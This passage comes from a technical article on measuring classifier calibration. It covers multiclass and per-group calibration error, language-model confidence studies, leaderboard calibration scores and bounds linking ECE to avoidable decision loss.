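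Methods that don't use binning have this problem too. Hegazy and colleagues point out that the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of classes, even if the observed frequencies vary smoothly with the predictions. Gupta and Ramdas consider it infeasible to verify full calibration with as few as four or five classes. One way to reduce the number of cases needed is to merge classes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues combined the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups and drew an arrow in each cell of the triangle from the average prediction to the observed frequencies. The plot doesn't show errors within a group.

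Kernel smoothing estimates calibration error without dividing the predictions into cells. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, by Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, extends it from a single probability to the full list of class probabilities. The method weights cases with a Dirichlet kernel, a function designed for probabilities that add up to 1, and averages the distance between the predictions and the smoothed frequencies. On synthetic data with four and eight classes, its estimate approached the true error as cases were added, while the binned estimates were still poor at 20,000 cases. The method compares every pair of cases, so 10,000 cases require about 100 million weights.

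Widmann and colleagues avoid estimating the frequencies altogether. They multiply the errors of pairs of different cases, as the confidence interval for the L2 distance does within each bin:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}K\bigl(f(x_i),f(x_j)\bigr)\sum_{k}\bigl(y_{ik}-f_k(x_i)\bigr)\bigl(y_{jk}-f_k(x_j)\bigr).$$

Here K(·,·) is large for similar predictions, and yᵢₖ is 1 if case i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. The products average zero if the classifier is calibrated, and the average is positive if similar predictions tend to err in the same direction. The estimate has no bias, but its size depends on the choice of kernel. If the kernel is 1 for identical predictions and 0 otherwise, the expected value of the estimate for the three-class example is 0.00009. The estimate is more useful for testing whether the classifier is calibrated than for measuring how far off it is.

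V-ECE, the 2026 estimator based on recalibration, also works with whole lists of class probabilities. Berta and colleagues estimated the sum of the absolute gaps over the classes in their benchmark of 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes. The median true value was 0.057. This sum is at least as large as the sum of the class-wise ECEs. For the six predictions of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, it is 0.2 even though every class-wise ECE is zero.

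V-ECE typically recovered about 70% of this sum and was too high in at most 10% of the tests. The kernel estimator of Popordanoska and colleagues was too high in 99% of them, so its good results on synthetic data didn't carry over to these tests. As with a single event, estimating the sum of absolute gaps requires only the direction of each correction, but the estimate still depends on how good the recalibration function is. V-ECE's default combines temperature scaling with a set of decision trees. Simpler functions recovered only 55–67% of the absolute error and 4–14% of the squared error. A high V-ECE is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a low one may just be the result of a recalibration function that missed the errors.

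Another approach is to check calibration only for the ways the predictions will be used. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) proposes a definition that covers every question of the form "does the case belong to this set of classes?", for example whether a picture shows any kind of animal. The data and computing time it requires grow only polynomially with the number of classes. Hegazy and colleagues let the user specify a payoff and compare the payoff expected from the predictions with the one obtained, over the range of expected payoffs where the error is largest. For someone who gains 1 if the third class occurs and nothing otherwise, the error in the three-class example is 0.0078, the same as that class's ECE, because the gap is again multiplied by the share of cases.

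### Making a bad class visible

With few classes, the clearest display is a row of calibration curves, one per class, with the same axes and a histogram under each. Kull and colleagues recommend drawing a calibration curve for every class. The histograms need a logarithmic scale, or the 9,800 predictions of 0.01 would make the bar for the 200 predictions of 0.90 hard to see. Each point should be labelled with its number of cases. In the example, the third panel would have one point on the diagonal and a second, labelled "200", 39 percentage points below the diagonal.

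A table next to the curves can list the classes from the highest L2 distance to the lowest:

| Class | Cases | Expected / observed | L2 | L2 from noise alone | Times predicted | Confidence → accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 1.39 | 0.055 | 0.003 | 200 | 0.90 → 0.51 |
| 1 | 5,929 | 0.99 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 9,800 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| 2 | 3,871 | 0.99 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0 | – |

The third class stands out in almost every column. Its L2 distance is 17 times what noise alone would produce, its predicted probabilities add up to 39% more cases than there are, and its accuracy is far below its confidence. The last two columns separate the cases by predicted class, as Gupta and Ramdas recommend, and show that the classifier never predicts the second class, although 39% of the cases belong to it. A top-label error therefore contains no information about the probabilities of that class.

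A panel for each of 1,000 classes would be too much to read. A scatter plot with one dot per class, with the number of cases on the horizontal axis and the L2 distance on the vertical axis, shows which classes are worth plotting in their own panels. The number of cases matters because a rare class that the model also seldom predicts can't have a large L2 distance, so one should compare it with classes of similar size.

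Some of these classes will look miscalibrated by chance. If all 1,000 classes were calibrated and each had a 5% chance of exceeding its noise threshold, about 50 would exceed it. One can use a stricter threshold, or pick out the suspicious classes on one half of the data and measure their gaps on the other half. A class that is off by 39 points on 200 cases will still look miscalibrated under either method, but a class with ten cases usually needs more data to show whether it is miscalibrated.

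## Measuring calibration for each task and group

Suppose a model handles two tasks with 1,000 cases each, and predicts a 0.70 probability of an event in every case. The event happens in 90% of the cases in task A and 50% of the cases in task B.

| Data | Predictions | Prediction | Observed frequency | ECE | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Task B | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
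| Both pooled | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled calibration curve has a single point, which lies on the diagonal. The L2 distance is also zero, because the 200 surplus events in task A and the 200 missing ones in task B cancel before squaring. L2 reveals the error only if it is computed for each task before the results are combined.

The size of the loss follows from a short calculation. Among the cases with a given prediction, write w_t for the share that comes from task t, and d_t for the observed frequency in that task minus the prediction. Then

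$$\sum_t w_t d_t^2 = \Bigl(\sum_t w_t d_t\Bigr)^2 + \text{Var}(d).$$

The left side is the average squared gap with the tasks kept apart. The first term on the right is the squared gap after pooling, and the second is the variance between tasks, which pooling removes. In the example this is 0.04 = 0 + 0.04. If the bins are the same throughout, the pooled L2 distance therefore never exceeds the root-mean-square of the tasks' distances, and the pooled ECE never exceeds the average of their ECEs. Both averages weight each task by its number of cases. Low errors on every task guarantee a low pooled error, but the pooled error can also be low when individual tasks have high errors.

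The pooled result also depends on the mix of tasks. If task A supplied three quarters of the cases, the pooled frequency would be 80% and the gap 0.10, with no change in either task. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) stress in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that calibration is defined relative to a data distribution, so a model can be calibrated on one question set and not on another.

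Recalibrating the pooled predictions can't fix this, because a correction that uses only the score must move every 0.70 to the same new value, which helps one task and harms the other. If the correction also uses the task, it can change 0.70 to 0.90 for one task and 0.50 for the other, which lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

### A heart-disease model whose errors depend on age

Groups can also be drawn from within a single task. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth (2023) trained a neural network to predict cardiovascular disease from a public set of 70,000 patient records. They used 49,000 for training, 6,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing, and corrected the probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to held-out outcomes. After this correction, the ECE for confidence in the predicted class was 0.74%, and the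 reliability diagram followed the diagonal almost exactly.

They then calculated the ECE with patients grouped by age instead of by confidence. In each age group, they took the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, then averaged these gaps, weighted by the number of patients. The result was 2.04%, almost three times the ordinary ECE. The network was underconfident for younger patients, by five percentage points or more at some ages, and overconfident for older patients. At 45, its average confidence was 76%, and it was right about 79% of the time.

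The hidden error is modest, but chance can't explain the pattern. Even if the model were calibrated at every age, ten age groups of 1,500 patients would show an average gap of a little under one percentage point. An ECE of 0.74% is about what a perfectly calibrated model would produce, but 2.04% is more than twice that.

In the same paper, a network that predicts from 1994 census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year has a much larger one. The table shows the average gap by confidence and by age.

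| Correction | ECE | Average gap by age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| Beta calibration, which uses only the score | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Beta calibration fitted separately to age groups | 1.64% | 2.11% |

The two numbers in the first row are equal because the uncorrected network was overconfident at every age and confidence level, so both averages equal its overall bias. The standard correction removed that bias but left errors of opposite sign at different ages, with a gap of 23 points at the worst age. Fitting the correction separately to each age group removed most of this error without raising the ECE.

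Kelly and Smyth suggest ranking the variables in a data set by this average gap to decide which ones to plot. For the income network, years of education ranked first (9.95%), followed by age, weekly working hours (7.94%) and a census weight (5.06%). But grouping by age has the same weakness as grouping by score, because confidences that are too low can cancel others that are too high within a group. They prove that a model can have no gap at any age and still have a large ECE. If there are enough cases, it is safer to bin the confidences within each age group and compute the L2 distance there.

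### Different risks behind one score

If a model is calibrated at a score of 0.70, the cases that receive that score have an average risk of 70%, but their individual risks can differ. Every case might have a risk of 70%, or the event might be certain for 70% of the cases and impossible for the rest. Each case has only one outcome, so both possibilities produce the same data, with events in 70% of the cases and in no visible order.

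The Brier score registers this variation, though it doesn't identify it. If r is the risk of a case and the score s is calibrated, the expected squared error at that score is

$$s(1-s) = E[r(1-r)] + \text{Var}(r).$$

The first term on the right is due to unavoidable chance, and the second comes from giving cases with different risks the same score. For the two tasks, the equation gives 0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04. Splitting the cases by a known variable shows only the variance between groups, so a model that passes a calibration check by age, sex and hospital may still give the same score to cases with very different risks.

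A classifier with a low ECE can still have large calibration errors within groups. Kelly and Smyth prove that a classifier with K classes can have an ECE of zero and an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.5 − 1/(2K) with respect to some variable, which is 0.25 for two classes. The gap can be even larger if a two-class model has 51% confidence in every prediction but is always right in one group, with 51% of the cases, and always wrong in the other. Its ECE is zero, but the average gap across the two groups is 0.50.

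### Language models on different question sets

Language models answer questions on almost any subject, so a single calibration figure for a model pools many tasks. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They asked each model for an answer and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer was right. Across all the questions, stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were right.

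The nine-point difference applies to very few individual cases. The table gives the ECE of four models on each set, with the average confidence minus the accuracy in brackets, in percentage points.

| Question set | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true or false) | 0.08 (+8) | 0.04 (−3) | 0.15 (+14) | 0.08 (+8) |
| SciQ (science) | 0.05 (−5) | 0.15 (−15) | 0.03 (−2) | 0.05 (−5) |
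| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 0.33 (+26) | 0.15 (−15) | 0.01 (+1) | 0.50 (+50) |
| SAT-EN (reading) | 0.17 (−16) | 0.22 (−22) | 0.07 (−6) | 0.15 (−14) |
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 0.45 (+44) | 0.02 (+2) | 0.11 (+8) | 0.24 (+24) |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 0.06 (−4) | 0.03 (0) | 0.03 (0) | 0.09 (+5) |
| Plain average | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have the same average but are poorly calibrated on different tasks. On HaluEval, the models rated prepared answers, about half of them deliberately wrong, rather than writing their own, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the prepared answers an average confidence of 96%. GPT-4o did worst on the logic puzzles, where it was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. That set has only 86 usable questions, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but a 50-point gap is far larger than chance would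 explain.

Overconfidence on one task can also offset underconfidence on another when results are averaged. Claude Sonnet 4 was 26 points overconfident on the logic puzzles and 16 points underconfident on the reading questions. In a test with equal numbers of both, its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by only five points.

Models were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people and call the hard-easy effect. To study it while keeping the topic the same, Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to guess their age at death and give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability that the guess is within that range, so the comparison doesn't depend on chance outcomes.

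| Margin | Average stated confidence | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models' confidence generally fell as questions got harder, but by less than their accuracy did. Claude Haiku 3 is the extreme case, with an average confidence of 80%. When Michael and colleagues regressed each model's overconfidence on question difficulty, Haiku's slope was 0.996. A slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had slopes of 0.05 to 0.33 and an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six. Some of that advantage may come from memory, since more than 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs that the model had seen the life tables in training. The hard-easy effect remained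 when the researchers excluded all answers with such signs.

How one obtains the confidence also matters. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence, rather than asking the model for a number. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four question sets. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models with further training to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated. The paper's explanation is that training on text rewards calibration only when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

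### Confidence that crowds onto a few values

Like people, language models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. On LifeEval, 91% of the confidences from non-reasoning models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%, and several models gave only multiples of 5%.

When confidences are round numbers, the treatment of bin boundaries matters. A confidence of exactly 0.90 lies on the boundary between two of the usual ten bins. The ECE formula in the paper by Michael and colleagues puts it in the lower bin, with 0.85, but the caption of their calibration plot puts it in the upper bin, with 0.95. If a model gives only 20 different values, it is better to make each value its own bin.

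Confidences can be much more crowded than this. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report their confidence and compared several ways of doing so. One of them, CoCA-lite, has the model state its confidence before it starts reasoning. Its confidences fell into only one or two of ten bins, too few to draw a curve, so the researchers left it out of some reliability diagrams. The table shows its results for a model with 30 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5.

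| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (mathematics) | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.805 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.614 | 0.190 | 0.571 | 0.804 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.621 | 0.183 | 0.495 | 0.804 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.049 | 0.756 | 0.487 | 0.805 |

The last column isn't in the paper. When all the confidences fall in one bin, the ECE is the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so we can calculate the average confidence from the other two. It is about 0.80 on every set. A constant confidence of 0.805 would also produce the paper's four Brier scores to within 0.001. The model was in effect answering "80%" to everything, which happened to be close to its accuracy in mathematics, the subject it was trained on.

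On the mathematics questions, CoCA-lite's ECE of 0.023 is nearly equal to the 0.022 of CALIBER, the method that Finlay and colleagues propose. CALIBER has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning. It trains the first number to match the model's success rate over many attempts at the question, and the second to match whether the particular answer is right. Its AUROC in mathematics was 0.797, so its confidences separated right answers from wrong ones. But its ECE rose to 0.111 on TriviaQA and 0.399 on SimpleQA, and nobody could have predicted either figure from the mathematics results.

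A correction can also work well on one task and barely help on another. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small language models for the components that raise stated confidence. In the Llama model, they replaced the activity of the ten most important components with a fixed average. The ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but only from 0.171 to 0.166 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Subtracting only part of the overconfidence signal left a higher ECE on PopQA (0.063) but gave a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161), probably because it preserved more of the difference between sure and doubtful answers.

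### Differences between languages

A model's calibration can change when the same questions are asked in another language. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight families, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on human translations of two question sets, one covering 15 languages and the other 122. They measured confidence as the probability the model gives to the option it chooses, instead of asking the model to state its confidence. The table shows the ECE on the 15-language set.

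| Model | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

Seven of the eight model families are better calibrated in English than in other languages. The exception, Olmo3, is poorly calibrated in every language. Among the other seven, the gap is smallest for Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, and larger for its predecessor Qwen2.5, whose text covers 29. Zhou and colleagues also found that in most languages other than English, probabilities read from a layer shortly before the last are better calibrated than those from the last layer itself. They suspect that training centred on English shapes the last layer most.

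LLaMA3's ECE averages 23.1% but ranges from 8.2% in Yoruba to 41.9% in Chinese. The model answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, so its low ECE there doesn't indicate competence. The Chinese figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. With an ECE of 41.9%, an accuracy of 23% and almost no ability to separate right from wrong answers, the Brier score should be about 0.35, but the paper reports 0.196. The other models' results support the general finding, but the exact size of LLaMA3's fivefold difference between languages is doubtful.

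### Humanity's Last Exam

The most often quoted calibration score for new language models comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields, compiled by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) asks models for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The score is the root-mean-square (L2) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

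The bins have equal mass. *AssertBench* (2025), another benchmark, appears to use the same routine, which sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into groups of a fixed size. *AssertBench* uses groups of 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests models on proofs in computer science, uses the released code with groups of 40, or about ten bins for its 398 problems. The leaderboard keeps the code's default group size. With groups of 50, chance would add at most about one point to the errors in the table below, so the group size matters little here.

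When the exam first appeared, every model had a calibration error above 80% and an accuracy below 10%, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Newer models do better on both. The last column of the table shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
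|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 20.3% | 34% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| Lowest error on the late-2026 leaderboard | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Highest accuracy on the late-2026 leaderboard | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |

Much of the improvement in calibration error since 2024 comes from higher accuracy, not from more careful confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is only three points lower than it would be if the model were certain of every answer. For the most accurate entry on the leaderboard, the difference is only six points. The exception is the entry with an error of 20%, where the difference is 34 points.

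A low error here doesn't guarantee informative confidence either. In the extreme case, described in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. o3 is a real example. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced each of its confidences with a random number between 0 and 100, and the error rose only from 34% to 36%. o3 had spread its confidences almost evenly over the scale, and its calibration curve showed no clear relation between confidence and accuracy.

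They then gave o3 the easy school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It solved 96.7% of them with an average confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24%, this time from underconfidence. When the prompt also asked it to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9%. o4-mini showed the opposite pattern, with an error of 57% on the exam and 3% on GSM8K. Which of the two models is better calibrated therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions and, to some extent, on the wording of the prompt.

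Small differences on this leaderboard deserve little weight. The L2 distance can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, but three of the four errors that Han and colleagues give for the exam are smaller than that difference. For o1, average confidence is 93% and accuracy is 8%, a difference of 85 points, but the calibration error is given as 83. The code may depart slightly from the formula, for instance by leaving out a bin, or the two averages may cover slightly different sets of answers.

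Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. If a model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, but the key is wrong for one question in ten, its measured accuracy drops to roughly 81%. According to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's makers partly replicated this finding and have since released a version that they continue to correct. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a separate revision and recomputes accuracy and calibration error for eight recent models.

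On other tests, more accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private questions to 15 models and scored their confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model did not have the best score, and newer models did not always improve on older ones. The Brier score reflects sharpness as well as calibration, so this ranking does not measure calibration alone.

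### A table of tasks by classes

A classifier with several classes and tasks needs a separate calibration measurement for each combination. Filters for harmful content are a typical case, because one filter may screen several kinds of text for several kinds of harm, and the base rates vary widely. Suppose a filter checks text from three sources for harassment and for threats. For each class, it gives a message a probability of either 0.01 or 0.80. The 0.01 predictions are calibrated for every source and class, so all the calibration error comes from the messages flagged at 0.80.

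| Source and class | Messages | Flagged | Harmful among flagged | ECE | L2 | 95% interval for L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, harassment | 10,000 | 500 | 78% | 0.0010 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.013 |
| Forum, threats | 10,000 | 100 | 79% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0 to 0.009 |
| Private messages, harassment | 10,000 | 400 | 79% | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0 to 0.010 |
| Private messages, threats | 10,000 | 200 | 40% | 0.0080 | 0.057 | 0.047 to 0.066 |
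| Game chat, harassment | 1,000 | 100 | 76% | 0.0040 | 0.013 | 0 to 0.039 |
| Game chat, threats | 1,000 | 5 | 40% | 0.0020 | 0.028 | 0 to 0.053 |
| **Average of the six** | | | | 0.0026 | 0.017 | |
| **Worst: private messages, threats** | 10,000 | 200 | 40% | 0.0080 | 0.057 | 0.047 to 0.066 |

The average and the worst cell should be reported together, because either alone is misleading. The average L2 distance of 0.017 does not show that three in five threat warnings in private messages are false, when the filter's probability implies one in five. The worst cell alone would suggest that the filter is useless, although it works well on the forum. If all the predictions were pooled instead, 72% of the flagged messages would be harmful, and the curve would show a gap of eight points, compared with 40 in the worst cell.

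The number of flagged messages is as important as the total. Threats in game chat have the same observed frequency as threats in private messages, but it rests on five messages. The interval for that cell starts at zero and reaches almost as high as the L2 distance of the worst cell, so the data are compatible with a calibrated filter and with a very bad one. (The intervals here come from the uncertainty in the observed frequency among flagged messages. When predictions vary continuously, the interval by Sun and colleagues takes that role.)

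Sun and colleagues suggest that a company whose interval includes zero can argue that the test data don't distinguish its model from a calibrated one. That argument becomes easier to make each time the data in a table like this are divided further, because cells with fewer examples have wider intervals. It should count only when the upper end of the interval is also low.

Like a long list of classes, a large table will contain some bad cells by luck. If each calibrated cell has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

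$$1-0.95^m$$

for m independent cells. This is 26% for six cells, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. Michael and colleagues' results for 11 models on six question sets make 66 cells, of which three would fail such a test even if every model were calibrated on every set.

Picking the worst cell makes this worse, because it favours cells that happen to have large sampling errors. Suppose the observed frequencies in 20 calibrated cells each have a standard error of five points. On average, the highest will be about nine points above its prediction, and a reader who sees only that cell will mistake the gap for a fault in the model. Small cells have the largest standard errors, so they tend to fill both the top and the bottom of any ranking.

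The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of cells. With 20 cells, each must then deviate by about three standard errors instead of two to count as miscalibrated. Threats in private messages easily meet this stricter standard, since the gap is 14 times the 2.8-point standard error that a calibrated filter would have there. The gap for threats in game chat is too small to count even at two standard errors. Reducing the standard error there to five points would require 96 flagged messages, which at the present rate would take about 19,000 game chat messages to collect.

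## What a low calibration error guarantees for decisions

People usually act on a predicted probability if it is at least some threshold t, and otherwise do nothing. For example, a hospital might call in a patient, or a moderator might remove a message. This rule can lead to a false alarm, which is acting when the event doesn't happen, or a miss, which is not acting when it does.

The threshold for acting follows from the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, set these costs to t and 1 − t. Any two costs can be put in this form by dividing each by their sum. If the event has probability q, acting costs t(1 − q) on average and not acting costs (1 − t)q. Subtracting the second from the first gives t − q, so acting has the lower average cost whenever q is above t. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in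 *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the example of an umbrella. If carrying it on a dry day costs 0.1 and being caught in the rain without it costs 0.9, one should take it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

If predictions are calibrated, a decision-maker who has only the predictions can do no better than to trust them. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if trusting the predictions is the best policy for every decision, the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

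### The bound on avoidable loss

When predictions are miscalibrated, a user could do better by remapping them first, for example by reading every 0.80 as 0.40. The avoidable loss is the average cost of trusting the predictions minus the average cost under the best remapping. Rossellini and colleagues prove that it is never larger than the ECE:

$$\text{avoidable loss} \;\le\; E\,\bigl|c(f(X)) - f(X)\bigr| = \text{ECE}.$$

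As before, c(s) is the height of the calibration curve at the prediction s. The proof looks at one predicted value at a time:

- If s and c(s) lie on the same side of the threshold, the user already takes the cheaper action, and there is nothing to avoid.
- If they lie on opposite sides, the user takes the wrong action and loses |c(s) − t| per case. Since t lies between s and c(s), this is at most the gap |c(s) − s|.

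Averaging over all predictions gives the bound.

The avoidable loss is often far below the ECE, because calibration errors change the decision only for predictions near the threshold. Suppose the predictions are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 and are all ten points too high, which is a special case of an example by Gopalan and Hu. The ECE is 0.10. At any threshold, only predictions less than ten points above it lead to the wrong action. These make up at most a ninth of the total, and acting on them loses 0.05 on average, so the avoidable loss is at most 0.006.

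Gopalan and Hu give the upper limit as twice the ECE, because they allow each error to cost up to 1, so the two costs can add up to 2. They call the largest avoidable loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 the calibration decision loss (CDL), and show that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le L_2^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

The squared L2 distance appears here because it equals the avoidable loss in one task, where the user names a number and receives a payoff of 1 minus the squared difference between that number and the outcome. For the hospital, the CDL is between 0.008 and 0.04.

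### What the bound means for the flagged patients

In the hospital example, all the avoidable loss comes from the 500 patients with a prediction of 0.80, of whom 200 have the complication. At t = 0.5, each error adds a loss of 0.5. Acting on all 500 produces 300 false alarms and a loss of 150, while acting on none of them would produce 200 misses and a loss of 100. The avoidable loss is 50, or 0.005 for each of the 10,000 predictions and 0.10 for each patient the hospital acts on. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

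| Threshold | Cost of acting on the 500 | Cost of leaving them alone | Avoidable loss per prediction | Avoidable loss per patient acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 210 | 60 | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 240 | 40 | 0.020 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the 40-point gap causes no avoidable loss, because a real risk of 40% still justifies acting. At a threshold of 0.8, the avoidable loss per prediction equals the ECE of 0.02, so no tighter bound holds in general.

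The guarantee limits the average avoidable loss over everyone who receives a prediction. The limit per patient acted on is 0.40 here, which is the ECE divided by the share of patients acted on, the same formula as for the gap in a single bin. If the hospital flagged 2% of patients or fewer, this limit would be 1 or more and would guarantee nothing, because the loss from a decision can't exceed 1 on this scale. If a false alarm and a miss each cost $1,000, the avoidable loss at t = 0.5 is $10 per prediction but $200 per patient called in.

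The bound also excludes loss that remapping can't avoid. A constant prediction of 3.9% for every patient has no avoidable loss at any threshold, but its total loss can still be higher than that of the hospital's model. At t = 0.5, the constant's loss per patient is 0.0195, compared with 0.0245 for the hospital's model. At t = 0.3, the constant's loss is 0.0273, compared with 0.0223 for the hospital's model, which has the higher ECE. Users can trust the probabilities of a model with a low ECE, but they need to compare total losses to decide whether to prefer that model to another.

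### Why the true ECE is hard to estimate

The bound requires the true ECE, which compares every predicted value with its own observed frequency. A binned ECE doesn't give the same guarantee. In the earlier bin with predictions of 0.64 and 0.76, the errors cancelled and the binned ECE was zero. A user with a threshold of 0.6 would act on the cases at 0.64, although the event happens in only 54% of them, and would lose an average of 0.06 per case.

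If a model gives only a few distinct values, as the hospital's does, its true ECE is easy to estimate. Most models give a different value to nearly every case, so each observed frequency comes from a single outcome. Rossellini and colleagues prove that this limits every method. Suppose a training procedure guarantees a low ECE, with high probability, for every possible data distribution. If the outcomes are uncertain, the procedure must usually produce a model that gives nearly all cases one of at most n² values, where n is the number of cases in the data. Logistic regression and Platt scaling produce a continuous range of values, so they can't come with such a guarantee.

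The true ECE can also jump when the predictions barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* shows this with two equally common kinds of case, a and b. The event never happens for a and always happens for b, so a model that predicts 0.5 for everything is perfectly calibrated. If the model instead predicts 0.499 for a and 0.501 for b, the observed frequency is 0 among the 0.499 predictions and 1 among the 0.501 predictions, and the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499.

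The binned ECE of the changed model depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is even or odd:

| Number of bins | Boundaries nearest to 0.5 | Binned ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| 15 | 0.467 and 0.533 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| 25 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0 |

An even number of bins, such as the software default of 10 listed earlier, puts a boundary at 0.5 and separates the two predictions. An odd number, such as the default of 15, puts 0.5 in the middle of a bin, where the errors cancel.

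The jump in ECE reflects a large avoidable loss, even though the predictions changed by only a tenth of a percentage point. The changed predictions separate the cases perfectly, but a user who treats them as literal probabilities doesn't use that information. With a threshold of 0.6, this user never acts, misses every event and loses 0.20 per case. Someone who knew that the event always happens when the prediction is 0.501 would lose nothing.

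### Distance from calibration

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* proposes a measure without such jumps. It is the average distance between a model's predictions and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor g:

$$\text{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} E\,\bigl|f(X)-g(X)\bigr|.$$

The changed model has a distance of 0.001, because a constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated and is that close to it. Changing a model's predictions by 0.001 on average changes the distance by at most 0.001.

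This stability makes the distance a poor guide to decisions. If we swap the two predictions, so that a gets 0.501 and b gets 0.499, the distance is still 0.001. But a user with a threshold of 0.5 now acts in exactly the wrong cases and loses 0.5 every time, all of it avoidable. Rossellini and colleagues give a similar example with a base rate of 75%.

Predictions and outcomes alone are only enough to estimate a range for the distance from calibration, although Rossellini and colleagues count it as easy to estimate. This is because the nearest calibrated predictor may use information about the cases that the predictions don't contain. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* constructs two data sets with the same predictions and outcomes in which one distance is roughly the square of the other. For an upper limit, the paper recommends adding the bin width to the binned ECE. With ten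 bins, the hospital's limit would be 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, which is valid but not very informative.

### Cutoff calibration error

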